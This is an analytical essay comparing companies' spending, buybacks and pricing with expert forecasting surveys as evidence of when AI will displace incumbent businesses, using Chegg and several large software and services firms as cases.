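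The February fear may have been wrong, if customers keep paying incumbents for decades, or early, if they leave or shrink their contracts in 2028 or 2029. Either way, we would expect incumbents to report good results in the summer of 2026, because most customers were still partway through contracts signed before Cowork existed.

The results should therefore change opinions only slightly. Suppose 90 percent of software companies that will be fine in 2030 report strong growth in mid-2026, and so do 70 percent of those that will have lost half their revenue by 2030. Someone who thought a company had a 30 percent chance of being displaced by 2030 should lower that to 25 percent after a strong quarter. Customer retention would be better evidence, as Axios pointed out in February, and so would the length of new contracts.

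### How long did Chegg look healthy?

Chegg, an American company that sells homework help to students by monthly subscription, is a rare incumbent whose displacement by generative AI already has a date. If displacement means losing half of a product line's revenue, it happened in the third quarter of 2025. Chegg took in $164.7 million in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and $77.7 million in the same quarter three years later. (These are figures for the whole company, which also teaches languages and job skills, so homework help may have got there slightly sooner.)

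That was less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, but the decline was slow at first. On 1 May 2023 the chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was hurting growth in new customers, and the shares fell by almost half the next day. Revenue that quarter was only 6 percent lower than a year earlier. The year-on-year decline was 11 percent in the second quarter of 2024 and 43 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

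Chegg's revenue had barely moved by August 2023, so someone applying the reasoning of August 2026 would have concluded that the panic was overdone. Chegg is an extreme case, because students can cancel in any month, a free chatbot does much the same job, and the company has to replace each year's graduates with new subscribers. Business software customers are much slower to leave, so two good quarters at Salesforce are even weaker evidence about 2029 than Chegg's first two quarters were about 2025.

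Chegg's spending gave little warning. These are its annual figures in millions of dollars, with research meaning what Chegg calls technology and development:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 767 | 716 | 618 |
| Research | 197 | 192 | 170 |
| Capital spending | 103 | 83 | 75 |

Chegg's research spending fell more slowly than its revenue in 2023, so it rose as a share of revenue. Capital spending fell by 19 percent that year, almost three times as fast as revenue. This might be the start of harvesting, but most of the cut became visible only after Rosensweig had spoken publicly about ChatGPT. An outsider would also have had good reasons besides AI to expect lower spending, because revenue had started to slip in 2022, when the pandemic boom in online study was over and Chegg was leaving the textbook business.

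The job cuts came later still. Chegg cut 4 percent of its staff in June 2023, 23 percent in June 2024, 21 percent that November, 22 percent in May 2025 and 45 percent in October 2025. Ignoring other hiring and departures, these cuts leave about a quarter of the original workforce. Every large cut followed a fall in revenue that investors could already see.

The earliest sign came in April 2023, two weeks before the warning, when Chegg said it was building a study assistant called CheggMate on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. As discussed earlier, announcing a product takes little commitment, and plenty of companies that weren't in danger announced something similar that spring. Chegg had real cause to worry, but nothing in its announcement set it apart from theirs.

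The share price would have misled an outsider in a different way. Chegg had lost about three-quarters of its peak value before ChatGPT came out, mainly because students were returning to classrooms and fewer were enrolling. Reforge's *Is Your Product at Risk of AI Disruption?* (2025) nonetheless uses an 87.5 percent fall in Chegg's value as an early example of what AI can do to a product. Anyone who attributed the whole fall to AI would have wrongly concluded that investors began to fear AI in 2021.

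### Five companies compared

The table compares Chegg with four larger incumbents. Adobe sells design software, and Accenture is a consultancy that builds and runs other companies' computer systems. The figures are rounded from the companies' reported results, for financial years that end in different months. The table covers only what managers did before the February sell-off.

| Company and years | Capital spending | Research, share of revenue | Buybacks | Staff | Acquisitions | Pricing |
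|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, years to January 2023 and January 2025 | $0.8bn to $0.7bn | 16% to 14% | $4.0bn to $7.8bn | 79,000 to 76,000 | Agreed in 2025 to buy Informatica, a data company, for $8bn | Raised seat prices; launched Agentforce at $2 per conversation |
| Adobe, 2023 and 2024 | $0.4bn to $0.2bn | 18% to 18% | $4.4bn to $9.5bn | 30,000 to 31,000 | Abandoned $20bn purchase of Figma | Raised some subscription prices; sells credits for AI features |
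| Accenture, years to August 2023 and August 2025 | $0.5bn to $0.6bn | 2.0% to 1.2% | $4.3bn to $4.6bn | 733,000 to 779,000 | $2.5bn to $1.5bn, with $6.6bn in between | Reported lower prices across much of its work |
| Thomson Reuters, 2023 and 2024 | $0.5bn to $0.6bn | No comparable figure; over $200m a year on AI | $1.1bn to $0.6bn | About 26,000 in both | Bought Casetext, a legal AI company, for $650m | Charges more for products with AI |
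| Chegg, 2022 and 2024 | $103m to $75m | 26% to 28% | $150m in late 2023, then mostly bought back debt | About three-quarters cut by late 2025 | Bought Busuu, a language-learning company, for over $400m in January 2022 | Kept monthly subscriptions |

Capital spending is uninformative here, as the earlier evidence on renting AI suggested it would be. Salesforce's capital spending was less than 2 percent of its revenue, and the company spent about 12 times as much buying back its own shares.

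Salesforce's falling research share and smaller workforce are better explained by cost cutting than by harvesting. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, it announced that it would cut about a tenth of its staff. Activist investors were demanding higher profits at the time, and the plan would almost certainly have been the same without ChatGPT. Its later cuts do involve AI. In September 2025 Benioff said that agents had let him reduce the customer support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000. That shows he trusts AI with support work, which is more worrying for call-centre companies than for Salesforce's shareholders.

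The Informatica purchase and the price per conversation are better evidence of what Salesforce's managers expect. Informatica's software collects and cleans up a company's data, so spending $8 billion on it fits the belief that data will hold its value as user interfaces lose theirs. Charging per conversation protects some revenue if customers need fewer seats. The CODEW's *Enterprise Software Watch* (2026) reports that Salesforce was piloting another pricing model by September 2026. A pilot is easy to cancel, but a company that expected per-seat pricing to last would have little reason to keep experimenting with alternatives. I think the managers expect to sell fewer seats but believe they can keep their customers.

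Accenture hired 46,000 more people in two years, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI would soon do most of their work. It could still have believed this, since a consultancy can let people go far more cheaply than it can abandon a building. In September 2025 Accenture announced an $865 million restructuring and said it was letting go of people it didn't think it could retrain. By then its workforce had shrunk by about 12,000 in three months. The American government was also cancelling consulting contracts that year, so AI is only part of the explanation.

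Thomson Reuters made the clearest defensive move of the five. It agreed to buy Casetext for $650 million in June 2023, two and a half years before Anthropic's legal plugin frightened its investors. Suppose its legal business was worth $20 billion and its managers thought Casetext would save a fifth of that if AI threatened it. By the formula for defensive spending, the price was worth paying if they saw at least a 16 percent chance, roughly, of losing the business. If they expected to save half of the business, the minimum drops to 6.5 percent. The true minimum is lower in both cases because Casetext's products would also bring in new revenue. Either way, the managers were taking the threat seriously in 2023, but the purchase doesn't show whether they expected it to arrive in 2026 or 2033.

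Adobe's figures can be read in very different ways. It kept research spending at 18 percent of revenue and added a few staff, as a confident company would. It also spent more than twice as much on buying back its own shares as on research.

### Why buybacks are so hard to interpret

Managers may buy back shares because they are harvesting the business, or because they hold nearly the opposite belief about displacement and think investors' unfounded panic has made the shares cheap.

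We can learn a little more by comparing a buyback with a dividend, which pays the same cash equally to every shareholder. The company that earns $10 million a year is worth $71 million if r is 7 percent and investors expect a displacement hazard of 7 percent. It has a spare $10 million to return.

| Hazard managers believe in | Business is worth, in their view | $10 million buys shares worth |
|---|---|---|
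| 3% | $100 million | $14 million |
| 7% | $71 million | $10 million |
| 14% | $48 million | $6.7 million |

Managers who put the hazard at 3 percent should buy back shares, because the shareholders who stay gain $4 million. Managers who agree with investors have no reason to prefer either method. Managers who put the hazard at 14 percent should pay a dividend, since a buyback would overpay the shareholders who leave. So a company that chooses a buyback is acting as if its managers think the hazard is no higher than the share price implies. Like the approval of a building, this gives only an upper bound. A company that harvests because its managers share investors' pessimism can also buy back shares, so a buyback doesn't show whether a company is harvesting or confident.

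Even that bound is uncertain, because companies prefer buybacks for other reasons. Many shareholders pay less tax on buybacks. Executives' bonuses often depend on earnings per share, which rise when there are fewer shares. Technology companies also pay staff partly in new shares and buy back others to stop the total from growing. Salesforce gave its employees about $3.2 billion in share-based pay in the year it bought back $7.8 billion, so roughly 40 percent of the buyback may have only offset new shares.

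The changes in the table also have ordinary explanations. Adobe had been saving to buy Figma, and when regulators' objections ended that deal in December 2023, it was left with billions of dollars and no planned use for them. Thomson Reuters bought back less stock in 2024 partly because it had nearly finished selling a large stake in the London Stock Exchange Group, and those sales had funded earlier payouts. The two figures are therefore little evidence that Adobe's view of AI changed sharply in one year, or that Thomson Reuters' view changed in the opposite direction.

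Buybacks are easier to interpret alongside what else the company is doing. ServiceNow authorised $5 billion of repurchases in early 2026 while forecasting 20 percent growth in subscription revenue for the year, according to Fintool. It also planned to charge for AI agents and devices as well as human users. A company building new ways to charge customers isn't running itself down for cash, so the buyback more likely reflects confidence. Its shares had fallen 35 percent since New Year, so the same $5 billion would buy about 54 percent more of them. As with the telephone companies, though, the announcement may have been meant mainly to calm shareholders.

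Managers can also be sincerely confident and wrong. In November 2023, six months after telling investors that ChatGPT was hurting its growth, Chegg committed $150 million to buying back its own shares, more than it spent on research in any nine months of that year. The share price had already fallen by more than half since the spring. By the logic of the table, the buyback implies that Chegg's managers thought displacement was no more likely than investors did. Investors had greatly underestimated the threat, and by the end of 2024 the shares had lost more than 80 percent of their value.

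## Do firms' choices tell us more than expert surveys do?

In October 2023, a month before Chegg committed $150 million to buying its own shares, the research organisation AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do various kinds of work. The researchers had no stake in a business like Chegg's, which gives an outsider who distrusts its managers a reason to consult their forecasts. But such forecasts are a weak guide to displacement, because researchers have often expected AI advances later than they came, and hardly any survey asks when a company will lose its customers.

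### What AI Impacts asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the researchers surveyed gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation, they gave even odds only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. One possible reason is that AI Impacts asked about four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, just before asking about all occupations, which may have reminded people of the obstacles.

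The form of the question mattered too. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50 percent, and their combined answer was 17 years away. It gave others a set of future years and asked for the probability by each, and their answers put the 50 percent chance 34 years away. If the hazard is constant, these answers imply annual rates of 4.1 and 2.0 percent. Managers deciding whether to build a call centre aren't answering a survey question, so their choice at least avoids this problem.

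One of the 39 tasks on the list was telephone banking services, which is the call-centre company's whole business. The researchers thought there was at least an even chance that AI would be able to do it by 2033. But a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build the system within a year, even if it never chose to, and AI Impacts told respondents to ignore adoption. Their answer therefore estimates when AI will be capable of the task, and leaves out the contract, the regulator and the old account software that delayed displacement by four years in the first section's example.

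### Too slow about AI, too fast about hydrogen

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged that the researchers had been about right overall. But the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. The surveys are consistent with that surprise, since the predicted date for machines doing every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

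The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

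The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. These outcomes depended on construction costs and paying customers, as displacement does. The hydrogen forecasts are therefore a reason for caution about moving every displacement date earlier because experts underestimated AI.

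Individual forecasters in the tournament were no more accurate than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasters, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which favours simple rules like these. So an outsider who wants to show that company budgets are useful should compare them with a trend line as well as with a survey.

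The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

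Something similar happened in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

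The experts have been revising their views, but their long-range forecasts still point to distant dates. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The definition requires a commercially available system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as they do. This definition is closer to business conditions than AI Impacts' is, but a system could meet it even if customers refused to switch.

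LEAP has had trouble with wording too. One question asked what share of the panel would later describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as the chances of each outcome. These differ because someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised the text after critics pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

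### Forecasters who got AI right still got the money wrong

Epoch AI, a research group, scored 421 people's forecasts about 2025, made for the AI Digest. The forecasters predicted AI capability well. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40 percent and the best AI score was 40.7 percent. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

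Part of that error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19 billion, still far too low. These were also unusually bold forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Predicting what AI can do evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting how much customers will pay for it, and displacement depends heavily on how much they will pay.

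Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted would happen in six months typically took six to 18. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054, but OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one.

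The leaders' good record may not be a reason to watch threatened companies, because the leaders are building AI and can see models months before anyone else. The managers of a call-centre company can't, though they do know which client banks are unhappy. Also, Todd scored what the leaders said, which may differ from what they would have bet their budgets on.

Some forecasters did expect AI to progress faster than it has. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. Yet even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's count, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

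These misses share a cause, so they should not be counted as separate evidence that experts are too slow. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd set many of his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one. The faster trend continued, so nearly all the forecasts about AI were wrong in the same direction. Forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now.

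The surveys cover quite different ground:

| Survey | Questions about capability | Questions about adoption or money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 39 tasks, all tasks and all occupations | None among its timing questions |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | AI benchmarks | Software's share of the American economy, due in 2030 |
| LEAP, 2025 and 2026 | Benchmarks, length of tasks, general AI | Share of work done with AI's help, junior hiring, data-centre capacity |
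| AI Digest, for 2025 | Five benchmarks | Revenue of three AI companies |

None of these results is a forecast of how much revenue an incumbent will lose. AI companies' revenue comes closest, but it can grow without reducing any incumbent's revenue. If a bank pays Anthropic $1 million to do work that the bank's own staff used to do, the call-centre company loses no revenue.

Experts who give an early date for a capability may not even expect the AI to be useful. In LEAP's fifth survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that many of the superforecasters thought this wouldn't mean much, because the test includes so many questions about weather, sport and finance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so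 it has a reason to play down the threat, but the superforecasters' explanations it quotes support its reading.

### What it means to add information

A signal adds information if it improves a forecast that already includes the survey, even if the signal alone is less accurate than the survey. A consultancy report that copies the survey's probabilities is exactly as accurate as the survey but adds no information. A company's budget might be a much worse forecast and still add information if its managers know about contract renewals that the researchers don't.

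To test this, an outsider needs a list of past cases. For each product line, they write down the survey's probability of displacement within five years, whether the company cut its investment, and what happened. They then fit a regression:

log odds of displacement = a + b × log odds from the survey + c × cut

Here "cut" is 1 if the company cut its investment and 0 if it didn't. The number c measures how much a cut changes the forecast once the survey is included. If c is 0.405, a cut multiplies the odds by 1.5, because e^0.405 is 1.5. If c is zero, the cut adds nothing. The outsider should fit the equation to older cases and test it on newer ones, since almost any extra variable will seem to improve forecasts of the cases used to fit the equation.

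Another way is to compare the forecasts' Brier scores with and without the cuts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if displacement happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

Suppose the survey gives each of 1,000 product lines a 30 percent chance of displacement, and AI displaces 300 of them. The survey alone scores 0.210. Suppose also that companies made cuts in 45 percent of the lines that AI went on to displace, and in 30 percent of the others. An outsider who used the cuts would forecast 39 percent for the lines with a cut and 25 percent for the rest, and would score 0.206.

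That improvement is only 2 percent, even though the cuts contained real information, and random variation would easily obscure it in a small sample. An outsider would need about 400 product lines with known outcomes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, and more if lines in the same industry tend to fall together, as they surely do.

It isn't clear that anybody has run this test for displacement by AI, and there are still very few outcomes to run it on. In a related exercise, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses AI companies' revenue to help estimate how much computing it would take to build an AI that a leading laboratory would rather keep than its human programmers. But the revenue belongs to the firms selling AI, and the forecast is about capability rather than displacement. Kakhbod and colleagues did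 part of the test with older technologies. Their patent measure predicted which companies' profits would fall, but that doesn't show whether it would have improved on expert forecasts at the time.

### Five cuts and one survey

Suppose experts had been surveyed about displacement and had put the chance that AI will displace call-centre companies within five years at 30 percent. One company then cuts its investment. If such a cut is 1.5 times as likely when displacement is coming as when it isn't, the odds of displacement rise from 0.43 to 0.64, and the probability from 30 to 39 percent.

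Four of its competitors then do the same. If the five decisions were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5^5, or 7.6, and the probability would be about 76 percent. But these companies serve the same banks and hire the same consultants. Suppose their decisions have a correlation of 0.75, even after allowing for whether displacement is really coming. A common approximation treats n equally correlated signals as equivalent to

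n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. The five companies then count as 5/4, or 1.25. The combined ratio is 1.5^1.25, or 1.66, and the probability is about 42 percent.

The formula comes from the fact that an average of five such signals is as noisy as an average of 1.25 independent ones. Using the result as an exponent is exact if the signals follow a bell curve and are all equally reliable and equally correlated. For yes-or-no decisions like these it is only a rough guide. The answer depends heavily on a correlation that outsiders have to guess:

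| Correlation between the five decisions | Equivalent independent companies | Probability of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 46% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |

Adding more companies of the same kind hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.75, 100 companies count as only 1.33 independent ones, and the probability is still 42 percent. The outsider would learn more from one company in another country with different customers.

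An estimate based on companies' cuts should also count the companies that didn't cut. If 45 percent of companies cut when displacement is coming and 30 percent cut when it isn't, each company that keeps investing multiplies the odds of displacement by 55/70, or 0.79. With three companies cutting and two still investing, the probability of displacement is 47 percent if their decisions are independent and 34 percent if the correlation between them is 0.75. Newspapers report cuts but seldom mention companies that keep investing, so a reader could easily greatly overestimate the probability.

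### Executives read surveys, and experts watch companies

The calculation so far assumes that the cuts reflect no information already in the survey. That may be wrong, because executives read forecasts. If a company cut its investment only because its board had seen the survey, the cut is equally likely whether the survey is right or wrong. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability should stay at 30 percent.

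Experts also draw on what companies do. In its late-2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists about data-centre capacity and the share of the largest technology companies' new hires who would have a year's experience or less. The median expert expected that share to stay near 7 percent until 2040, compared with 15 percent in 2019 and 2023. Some panellists gave AI as a reason for expecting little junior hiring, and some thought the data-centre boom was a bubble. If they had already adjusted their forecasts for what companies were doing, an outsider who adjusted those forecasts for the same behaviour would count it twice.

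The best way to separate what firms know from what experts have already said is to look for investment cuts that follow something the experts couldn't have known. A company that stops building a week after losing two bank customers to an AI supplier is probably reacting to the loss, but one that stops a week after a widely reported AI forecast may just be reacting to the forecast. Dates can also rule out influence from firms on experts, since answers to a survey that closed before a company announced its cut can't reflect that announcement.

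### Spending can change the outcome

A cut can also help cause the displacement it seems to predict. Suppose the call-centre company stops training its staff because its managers expect AI to take over. Callers wait longer, the banks grow impatient, and they move to an AI service two years sooner than they otherwise would have. In the data, the cut would look like an excellent forecast, even if the managers had been wrong about the original danger. This is a serious problem for anyone using the cut to find out what managers knew, though not for someone who only wants to predict displacement.

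Defensive spending has the opposite problem. Suppose that without protection, AI would displace 60 of every 100 companies whose managers are worried, and 30 of every 100 whose managers aren't. The worried managers all buy protection, which saves half of the 60. AI then displaces 30 of every 100 companies in each group. A regression would find that defensive spending doesn't predict displacement, even though the worried managers were right to worry.

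Across the economy, spending on AI also affects how fast AI improves. For the AI Impacts study (2024 preprint), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that only half as much of various inputs had been available over the previous decade. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, but that funding, training data, researchers' effort and better algorithms had also mattered substantially. So when incumbents rush to buy AI because they fear it, some of their money pays for better AI. The survey can't show how strong this effect is, because many of the answers were exactly 0 or 100 percent, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some people had misunderstood the question.

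### Old figures and managed figures

Both kinds of evidence go out of date. A building in a company's 2026 accounts may reflect a decision from 2024, and the journal version of the October 2023 survey appeared in October 2025. LEAP is much quicker, but the programming forecast shows that even a few weeks can matter. In a fair test, the outsider should use only what was public on the date of the forecast, because matching a 2024 decision with a 2026 survey would unfairly make the managers look slow.

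Firms' investment choices may also become less reliable signals once people rely on them. If analysts started to treat every cancelled call centre as a warning, managers would have a reason to cancel quietly or to call the cancellation a delay. They would probably not finish a $100 million building just to look confident, so the signals that are cheapest to fake should become unreliable first.

A single respondent to a large anonymous survey gains little by exaggerating. But surveys have a weakness when the panel's later opinion decides whether a forecast was right, as with LEAP's question on general AI, because some of the people making the forecast will help judge it.

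### Which source suits which question

Expert surveys, preferably read alongside a trend line, should be a better guide to what AI will be able to do than the budgets of threatened companies, because call-centre managers have no special knowledge of models that don't exist yet. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that forecasters also have a better record on AI capabilities than on other subjects, and that politics, the economy and culture are much harder to predict and will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

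A particular company's own choices should predict better than expert surveys whether it will lose its customers in the next year or two. Those choices reflect what managers hear from their customers, while a survey of AI researchers produces the same forecast for every call centre in the world. The most useful choices are responses to customers, such as new pricing or shorter leases, because they are the least likely to be based on what experts have already said.

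To forecast displacement about three to five years ahead, an outsider needs both surveys and evidence from firms' choices. A survey can suggest when AI will be good enough, and companies' contracts and pricing can suggest how long customers will take to switch. If the survey's median is 2028 and the contracts point to a delay of two to four years, displacement would come between 2030 and 2032. That range is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the survey's date, but this method at least keeps the forecast of AI's capability separate from the forecast of customers' delay.

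Surveys also have an advantage in measuring expectations about government action. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed in June 2026, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on sale. A rule like that could delay displacement at every foreign call centre at once. Managers' expectations of such a rule would be very hard to infer from a budget that also reflects wages, interest rates and the banks' plans.

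There is little reason to trust either firms' choices or expert surveys about what will happen more than five years ahead. Managers have little private knowledge about that period and tend to be far too confident in their forecasts, and long-dated bond yields are no easier to interpret. Experts at least consider the question directly, but nobody can yet tell which experts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their expectations for the rest of the century.
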